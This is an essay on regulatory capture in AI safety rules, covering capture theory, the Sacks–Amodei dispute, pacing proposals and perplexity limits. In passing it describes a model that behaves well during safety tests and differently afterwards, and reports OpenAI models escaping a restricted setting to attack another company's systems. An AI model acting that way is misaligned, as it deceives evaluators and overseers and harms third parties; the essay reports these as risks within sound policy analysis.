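# Regulatory capture in AI safety rules and its weight among existential risks

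## What regulatory capture and existential risk mean, and what would prove capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence turns rules away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. The idea comes from economics and political science, where scholars have used it to explain why governments regulated railways, airlines, banks and oil drilling in ways that suited the companies. It now comes up often in debates about AI safety rules, the laws and standards that aim to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some people who worry about this harm think it could include human extinction. This raises the question of how much it would matter if the firms that build these systems could shape the rules in their own favour, compared with flaws in the AI itself.

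Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. But people use the word loosely. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) read 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, from the way companies frame public debate to contested readings of privacy and copyright law. Their count covers what journalists reported and doesn't show how many rules went wrong as a result. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

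### Two conditions

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more strictly. The study, which draws on 17 interviews about AI policy with experts in government, universities and civil society, counts a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. The outcome can lie in what a rule requires, how officials enforce it, or how the responsible agency is set up. A bad rule that a government writes without industry influence is therefore not capture, and neither is a good rule that a firm persuades a government to adopt.

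A case from Ohio appears to meet both. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that prosecutors charged the electricity company FirstEnergy with bribing state politicians to put a friendly lobbyist at the head of the state's utilities commission and to pass a law bailing out the company's nuclear plants. If the charge is right, FirstEnergy paid to pick its own regulator, which is much harder to defend than subsidies for nuclear power that might be justified on other grounds.

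The influence condition fails in a case that scholars long treated as a classic example of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which oversaw American broadcasting, refused to widen the band of frequencies open to radio stations. Existing stations gained, since a wider band would have let in competitors. But David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the historical record and found essentially no evidence that the stations had pressed for the decision, as Moss and Carpenter recount in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the band left as it was, because this kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

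If an AI developer shows a regulator how easily a proposed safety test can be cheated and persuades it to adopt a harder one, the developer has influenced policy, but this isn't capture because the public benefits. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable because developers understand their systems in ways that officials often don't.

Groups other than AI firms could also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose livelihoods AI may threaten, and who would have their own reasons to sway the regulator. It adds that capture need not involve corruption.

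### From Stigler to corrosive capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in it. Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. The state can compel people, which no firm can lawfully do. An industry could use that power to obtain cash, but cash attracts newcomers who take a share of it, so keeping newcomers out is usually worth more. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

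The article's main test used limits on trucks to infer who had wanted a rule from who gained by it. By the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways, every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 on trucks that served two or more and therefore competed with trains, even though passing a second station does no extra damage to a road. Comparing all the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railway hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the trains. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

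By the time of Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006), economists had modeled many other routes to influence, including job moves between agencies and firms, lobbying with information, and threats. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes a broad and a narrow definition from the review. The broad one covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. The narrow one covers regulated monopolies that manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The broad definition does not require harm, so it would include the developer who suggested a better safety test. Dal Bó also described the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture as scarce.

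That scarcity bothered the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They distinguish two forms. In entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler described, established firms gain from strict rules that burden their rivals more. In corrosive capture, industry gets rules weakened, delayed, removed or left unenforced. As a possible case of corrosive capture, they cite two US federal agencies that ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. This is preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one.

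Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably now much more common, since so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment, where companies mostly want less regulation. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner accepts this observation in the same book, but argues that if firms now mostly fight regulation instead of taking hold of it, the word "capture" has lost its meaning. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for AI because two people can agree that AI firms will capture their regulators and still expect opposite results. Wei and colleagues found that most commentators on AI governance use the term only in Stigler's sense, while most of the experts they interviewed were more afraid of weak rules or none.

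Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express with a simple formula. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. Without capture, the rule is worth having if B − K reaches some minimum, η. Capture is weak if B − K − C still reaches that minimum, and strong if it doesn't. Set η at zero, and take a rule with benefits of 10 and costs of 6. A loss of 3 leaves the public 1 better off than with no rule, so capture is weak. A loss of 5 leaves it 1 worse off, so capture is strong and the public would do better to scrap or replace the rule. If the strong capture is corrosive, scrapping the rule may complete the weakening that the industry began, so a new rule or agency is more likely to be the sensible remedy.

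### What would prove it

Carpenter and Moss's complaint about earlier work is that a good story kept standing in for proof. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that someone else could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

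Suppose a large AI developer lobbies against a bill that would make developers hire outside auditors, and the final law doesn't require audits. A critic who suspects capture has to explain why audits would serve the public, and the developer's opposition isn't enough to show that. The critic then has to show that the law protects the public less well than the bill would have, since the law might have created a strong inspection agency instead. The hardest step is showing that the lobbying caused the change. Letters or drafts might show that the developer asked for the deletion, but legislators might have dropped the audits anyway because of the cost or a shortage of competent auditors.

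A law that matches what the developer wanted isn't enough to prove capture, mainly because every rule makes somebody better off. The economist Roger Noll warned that a search for winners, and for the organisations that represent them, is virtually certain to succeed whatever the policy. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter's chapter in the book, lists other possible causes of such a match. For example, officials may have given firms' concerns a reasonable weight, or the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing. Once large American firms had complied with a federal limit on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes to it. The economist Kip Viscusi presumed that they liked the obstacle it created for newcomers. He may have been right, but inertia or broad public support for the limit would look the same from outside.

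Evidence of motive proves little more. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body overseeing the railways. Olney reasoned that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost entirely in name only, and that it would favour the railways more as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it contains a prediction by an interested party, and someone would still have to check what the commission did. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) applies the same caution to AI. It cites Carpenter on this point and notes that large computational studies of public comments have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

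The law professor Sidney Shapiro, whom Birhane and colleagues quote, defines capture less strictly, as agencies consistently adopting policies that the regulated firms favour. This is far easier to show, which is an advantage because companies rarely publish their lobbying plans. Carpenter and Moss admit that their own test may miss real cases. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest to a proven American example, falls short on the third requirement. But Shapiro's definition also counts agencies that agree with an industry for good reasons, and it would not prevent the mistake that scholars made about the radio commission. The stricter test seems right for claiming that capture has happened, but too strict for deciding whether to guard against it, because precautions can make sense before capture is proven.

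Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can at least judge the legislators. This also makes the test awkward for AI, since many of the fights over AI rules take place in legislatures.

### Whose public interest

Many arguments about AI break down at the first requirement, even though it looks easy to meet. The legal scholar Engstrom (2013) observed that the standard definition of capture presupposes some view of the public interest, and that anyone alleging capture must make a difficult claim about what would have happened otherwise. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. The other goals included innovation, fairness, privacy, competitiveness and legal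 certainty, and several of the goals conflict. If a legislature delays a safety rule for two years after industry complaints, someone who cares most about innovation may consider the delay a sensible correction, while someone who cares most about preventing harm may consider it corrosive capture.

Carpenter and Moss mention the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and the cost-benefit calculations of welfare economics as possible yardsticks for the public interest, but don't choose between them. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a more practical one, which is to treat the statutes Congress has passed as the statement of the public interest and ask whether an agency has departed from them. This works tolerably well for agencies, but doesn't help if the industry shaped the statute.

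Whether a law shows capture also depends on what it is compared with. In 2018 California hurriedly passed a consumer privacy law to head off a stronger ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer. In Dickinson's account, legislators relied in part on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the law but still left it meaningfully expanding users' rights. Californians therefore got more protection than they would have had with no law, but less than the initiative offered. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture at most, and only if the initiative would have served the public better, which Dickinson does not assume.

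Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think that American AI policy was captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while lawmakers are still arguing over the rules.

### Existential risk, and where capture fits

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The definition covers futures in which people survive but can never recover, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. It excludes disasters, even terrible ones, from which civilisation would eventually recover. Most harms that people want AI law to prevent, such as fraud or discrimination, fall far short of existential.

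A risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. A race between AI developers is an example, because a company that fears coming second may cut its safety testing short.

Technical sources of risk lie in the AI system. For example, a developer might reward a model for passing safety tests, and the model might end up aiming to pass tests rather than to be safe. It would then behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Institutional sources of risk lie in the laws, agencies, firms and incentives around the system. An agency might have a legal duty to examine that model but no money to hire anyone who could spot the problem.

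An agency can be dangerously weak without capture being the whole explanation. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, commentators blamed the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, for acting as the oil company's rubber stamp. Christopher Carrigan's later study, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and elected legislators had pushed it in the same direction, and that the legislators had given it potentially conflicting aims.

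A captured AI safety rule is an institutional source of risk, and in most cases it would act as a risk factor, causing harm by letting through a technical flaw that a better rule would have caught. If a developer gets a testing requirement removed, the public loses a safeguard that it needs only if the developer's models are dangerous, in which case the missing test may be the reason nobody noticed in time. The two dangers are therefore linked, and how bad capture is depends heavily on how likely the technical flaws are.

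Some capture would not affect the risk of extinction. A licensing scheme that shut small companies out of AI might be a clear case of entry-barrier capture and raise prices for everyone without changing the chance of catastrophe. It might even lower that chance by leaving fewer companies to race each other. Anyone who calls capture an existential danger therefore needs to show, in addition to Carpenter and Moss's three points, that the departure from the public interest made an existential catastrophe appreciably more likely.

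## How strict safety rules can protect the firms that ask for them

A rule that costs a company money can still leave it richer if the rule costs its competitors more. This is called entry-barrier capture, and it is why some critics are suspicious when AI developers ask governments to regulate them.

### Why a firm might want regulation

Stigler saw that an industry could gain from the state's power to keep newcomers out. The public usually loses from this, but voters put up with it partly because the gains go to a few firms while the losses are spread thinly over everybody else. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups are bad at defending their interests because each member enjoys a political victory whether or not they helped to win it.

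Suppose a licensing rule lets four AI companies raise their prices and earn an extra $1 billion a year between them, at the expense of 200 million customers. Each company gains $250 million on average, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while each customer loses $5, and hardly anyone will read legislation to save $5. The rule also hurts people who would have started competing companies, and they have no trade association to speak for them.

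AI fits this account only partly, because the opponents of strict AI rules include venture capitalists and large technology companies, groups that are small in number, rich and well organised.

A firm can also gain without driving anybody out of business, as the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). If a rule raises a competitor's costs, the competitor has to charge more or sell less, and the firm can then raise its own prices or take some of the customers. The firm profits if it gains more this way than the rule costs it. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company accused the miners' union and the large coal companies of agreeing on wages that small mines couldn't afford. The large mines had more machinery and needed fewer miners for each ton of coal, so higher wages added less to their costs.

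Safety rules can protect the firms that ask for them because part of the cost of complying is fixed. A company needs lawyers, documents and test procedures whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. The table shows a hypothetical rule that costs every AI developer $5 million a year. The last column adds an exemption for firms with revenue below $500 million, the threshold in some American state laws.

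| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Without the exemption, the rule costs the smallest firm a thousand times more, as a share of revenue, than it costs the biggest. The smallest firm would probably close or sell itself. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit for the biggest firm, it can cover its own cost with $10 million in new sales, or 0.05% of its revenue.

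The exemption solves the problem for small firms but shifts some of it to mid-sized ones. A firm just over the threshold pays 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. If it normally keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, its revenue has to grow about $50 million past the threshold before it earns as much as it did just below. This is more a nuisance than a serious barrier, but the firms that have just crossed the threshold may be the ones the giant has most reason to fear.

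Paperwork probably matters less at the frontier than these sums suggest. A company that trains frontier models spends so much on computing that another $5 million would rarely decide whether it can compete. Rules that delay releases are more worrying. If every new model needs six months of official approval, an established firm can keep selling its existing model, while a challenger has no model to sell until its first one is approved.

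### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies rarely say they want protection from competitors, and it helps them if someone else supplies a better reason for the rule. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South campaigned to stop shops from selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought it wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same law because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument, and the bootleggers could quietly support those politicians without ever having to meet the Baptists.

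The bootleggers and the campaigners against alcohol wanted slightly different things, and the law restricted the sale of alcohol but not drinking it, which suited the bootleggers. Something similar happened after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described how environmental campaigners ended up on the same side as the producers of dirty eastern coal. The new rules in effect made new power stations install expensive equipment to clean their smoke, even if they burned cleaner western coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let power stations switch to western coal instead, and the eastern producers would have lost business.

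R Street, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. It cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25 percent rated its benefits as high, so the advocates have a receptive audience. The label doesn't make them wrong. Yandle's Baptists were sincere, and his theory would work equally well if they were right about alcohol. The theory fits AI awkwardly because one AI developer can play both parts. Its founders may honestly fear what the technology could do and also own shares that would rise if regulators held back their competitors.

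Metcalf claimed in *AI and Society* in August 2025 that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, and this background makes the claim plausible. Campaigners who warn of human extinction have about the strongest moral argument available, and few politicians want to look careless about it. The danger is also hard to measure, so a legislator may struggle to tell a requirement that reduces risk from one that only adds cost. Even the developers find this difficult. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that when his company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the effort. A large company can absorb that waste much more easily than a small one.

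If large developers did capture safety rules in this way, customers would pay more and have fewer products to choose from, and fewer companies would control a powerful technology. The rules might add little safety while reassuring the public that somebody had dealt with the problem. But a high potential for capture is not evidence that capture has happened. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules, no rules, and regulation that favours some policy goals too heavily over others. Only the last of these comes close to a strict safety rule that protects big firms.

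### The charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation that an AI company is using regulation to keep out competitors comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI adviser. In October 2025, he wrote on X that Anthropic was running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering, and blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

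Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, arguing that Anthropic was using fear to win strict rules that only it could easily obey. He said these rules would eliminate startups and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that the investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called that claim "complete and utter nonsense".

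Amodei replied on X that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or covered only the most advanced models. Sacks answered that any AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. He said companies would have to wait for approval of their models, and the United States would fall behind China.

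The exemptions are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, because exempt companies have no compliance costs. They are a weaker answer for a company that has just outgrown them, since a fixed cost takes a smaller share of a larger firm's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, so a fixed cost of $5 million would take less than 0.01% of it.

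Sacks's two complaints are also in tension. If a regulator delayed all frontier models for months, Anthropic's would be delayed too, and a leading company has a lot to lose from that. The delay would help Anthropic only if its models were approved faster than its competitors', or if it could earn enough from its existing models in the meantime. Both are possible, but Sacks would have to show that one is likely.

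Kahn sides mostly with Amodei because plenty of industries stay competitive under safety rules. San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Kahn admits that large chains find the rules easier to follow, but argues that the public is better off with food inspections than without. The comparison is fair but limited, because opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars, and losing a competitor does more harm in a market that has only a handful of serious ones.

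The word "fear-mongering" implies that the danger is invented, which is harder to maintain after the events of 2026. Kahn reports that in July some of OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted research setting and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks.

### Mandatory testing

Anthropic's requests are easier to judge than its motives. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to go beyond the disclosure laws his company had previously supported and regulate frontier models somewhat as governments regulate aircraft. Under his proposal, models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate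 the other dangers. The government could block a model that failed.

The developers of the largest models would bear most of the direct cost, including the cost of strong security for their systems, while anyone below the computing threshold would be exempt. A computing threshold is safer in one respect than a revenue threshold, which would exempt a young company with rich investors and almost no sales, even though it could train a very dangerous model. But a computing threshold would apply to that company while it was still small, when a fixed cost hurts the most. It would also exempt developers efficient enough to stay below it, so two equally dangerous models might face different rules.

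The government would have the power to block a competitor, based on the testers' findings. Amodei would limit that power to the four dangers and wants protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. For testing, he would accept either a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the private organisations depended on fees from a few large developers, they would have a reason to please those developers, and the protections would need to address that too.

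Open-weight developers have more cause for concern than startups do. Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse the release of an unsafe model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, but a company that has published the weights can't take them back. Regulators might therefore demand more certainty before they allow an open-weight release. Amodei says he wants to leave room for such models, and the regulators' caution could be justified, but it would still help companies that keep their models closed, as Anthropic does.

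### Agreeing to slow down

By September, Amodei wanted more than tests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has.
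2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step and called on governments to make its competitors match it. A company would make the same request whether it thought evaluators were necessary and didn't want to lose business by being the only one to admit them, or had already taken on an expense and wanted its competitors to have it too.

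Step two gives firms much more influence over one another. Suppose that three companies agree not to release a stronger model for a year. Each saves the money it would have spent on the race and can keep selling its current model without worrying that another will overtake it, while customers wait for a better one. Lawyers would call a similar agreement among oil companies a cartel. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and in that case an agreement is the only way for any of them to be careful. Whether the members want profit or safety, a fourth company outside the agreement would undermine it, so they would want the government to bind that company too.

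Who benefits also depends on the kind of limit. If the leading company has reached 100 on a capability scale and its nearest competitor 90, a ceiling of 105 stops the leader first and lets the competitor catch up. A shared speed limit of five points a year preserves the leader's advantage as long as both obey it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, which would make a speed limit convenient for it. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, and neither has an obvious interest in preserving Anthropic's lead.

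In a newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that, whether or not Amodei is sincere, the industry cannot police itself because its moral concerns and its financial interests will not align. Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Karpf also objects to comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, since the government's power to punish banks is why they listen to supervisors.

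Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bipartisan bill in July 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes it as a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. In September, Gold (2026) reported an attempt to attach an AI exemption to defence legislation in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

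An antitrust exemption that let AI developers warn each other about threats would do the public almost no harm. If one developer tells another that criminals have found a way around a common safeguard, neither gains much power over its competitors. The main danger is that large companies would share warnings only among themselves and smaller ones would learn of the threat later, but they could avoid this by letting any developer join. An exemption that let companies agree on release dates would be far more valuable to them, and would harm the public far more if they abused it.

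Critics doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues more mildly that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law is enough to distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion. If Miller is right, a broad exemption would do little for ordinary safety work and would mainly protect agreements that courts might otherwise strike down. It would be better for a public body to set the pace of AI development, or at least to approve each agreement and let excluded firms object.

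In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two passages from it that bear on the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei wants states to remain free, in most areas, to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he thinks a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable if its carelessness harms someone. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both, but complains that what Anthropic regards as good safety practice is still woefully inadequate.

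### Choosing the yardstick

Any limit on AI progress needs a way to measure that progress, and the choice of measure can help or hurt companies. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

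Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. At a perplexity of 2, the model does about as well as if it had narrowed each next fragment of a word down to two equally likely options. Researchers often give the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts OpenAI's loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these are perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross the first limit until they had reached a particular milestone in monitoring what their models do.

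OpenAI takes this measurement after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures. But he pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for good results. He warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

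Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss would treat them the same, so it would favour a company that is especially good at reinforcement learning. That company could keep improving its models after a company that relies on better pretraining had to stop.

This loophole may be large. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

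A loss limit would also depend on the text used to measure it. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so their numbers aren't comparable. Code full of repeated passages is easier to predict than varied code. If both companies had to stop at a loss of 0.76, the one with the more repetitive code would reach the limit first, even if their models were equally capable. A shared test that an outside body kept secret would remove most of this problem. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan called for outside evaluators, while the OpenAI essays named no one to check the companies' figures.

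None of this shows that OpenAI picked perplexity to help itself. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Anthropic has interests here too. It had already begun working with embedded evaluators, so a rule requiring them would change less for Anthropic than for a company that had none.

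Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their computing power. A limit on AI-performed research would most hurt a small company that uses AI because it can't afford hundreds of researchers. Every measure is likely to favour somebody, so it would be a mistake to let any single company choose which to use.

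### Judging the proposer and judging the rule

The clean-air case suggests testing a company's sincerity by offering it the same safety without the competitive advantage. A developer that wants mandatory tests because models are dangerous should be happy for the government to pay for its smaller competitors' tests. It should also accept an independent tester, a measure it didn't design, and a limit that stops its own models first. A developer that supports the tests but opposes all of these changes probably has a motive other than safety.

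Anthropic's published proposals don't look much like a plan to destroy startups, because they exempt smaller developers, leave liability in place and allow states to go further. Suspicion of regulatory capture is more reasonable for proposals to pace AI development, under which large companies would help decide how fast everyone may move and the leader might keep its lead by law. Public proposals are also easy to make, so what the company's lobbyists ask for once a bill contains specific numbers would be better evidence.

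Whether the public should want a safety rule depends on what the rule does, whatever the motives of the companies behind it. Suppose a testing law costs the public $2 billion a year in higher prices and delayed products. If it lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $10 billion a year, and the public should want it even if its backers care only about profit. If the reduction is only 0.01 points, the law is worth $1 billion a year, and the public loses however sincere the backers are. The first case could still involve capture if the companies had blocked a version that gave the same protection for $500 million a year.

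Motive matters more when nobody outside the company can check those numbers. Voters and officials then have to decide how far to trust the people who supply the numbers, and those people deserve less trust if they stand to make a fortune from the answer.

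## How control of information and expertise shapes the rules

Information capture is the influence a firm gains by controlling what policymakers know, or by supplying more information than they can check. A firm can shape a rule this way without offering anyone money or a job. Officials who write AI rules have to learn what the systems can do and how they fail, and the companies that build them usually know the most. Dickinson observes that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to the dominant technology firms, which have a stake in the rules.

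The fullest account of how AI firms do this comes from 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, and four with those at European think tanks. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

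| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Funding and steering of research | 10 |
| Selective release of information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Media coverage | 7 |
| Information overload | 1 |

These numbers measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any law. The list may have prompted some answers, and the interviewers approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Still, most of this influence happens in private, so asking people who have watched it is a sensible way to start.

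The experts mostly feared weak rules, and only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against their competitors. One expert argued that developers had no reason to do this yet because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That argument is weaker now, given how much Anthropic earns. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

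### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider at all. A company that keeps policymakers from seriously considering a remedy does not have to lobby against a bill to enact it.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America has to stay ahead. Senators echoed these claims, often without the original caveats. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

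The belief that nobody can stop AI affects which remedies lawmakers consider. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush and said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a pause. If Blumenthal, as chair, thinks a pause is impossible, the subcommittee has little reason to ask how one would work.

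It is harder to tell who influenced whom. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist and then Senator Cory Booker saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Nvidia didn't testify until the third. Senators also have their own reasons for wanting to beat China, and people may share a belief because it is true, or at least reasonable. Leach regards the promised benefits of AI as mostly hype, but a reader who expects AI to cure diseases will find less misunderstanding in the transcripts.

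Agenda-setting is easier to see when a company proposes a specific design for the law. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked the senators for "precision regulation", which would govern specific uses of AI but not the technology itself. This would move the duties from the company that builds a model to the companies that use it, though it sounds like a technical preference. A hospital would have to show that its diagnostic tool was safe, while the developer could train a much more dangerous model without breaking any rule. This matters for existential risk because an AI system that escapes its developer's control might do so before anyone has put it to a specific use.

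Companies can also turn a political question into an engineering one. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight over technical details, and likened this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. If a legislature ends up debating the right computing threshold for a certain kind of model instead of whether anyone should build it, groups without engineers have much less to contribute. Some technical debate is unavoidable, though, because a badly chosen threshold can ruin a good law.

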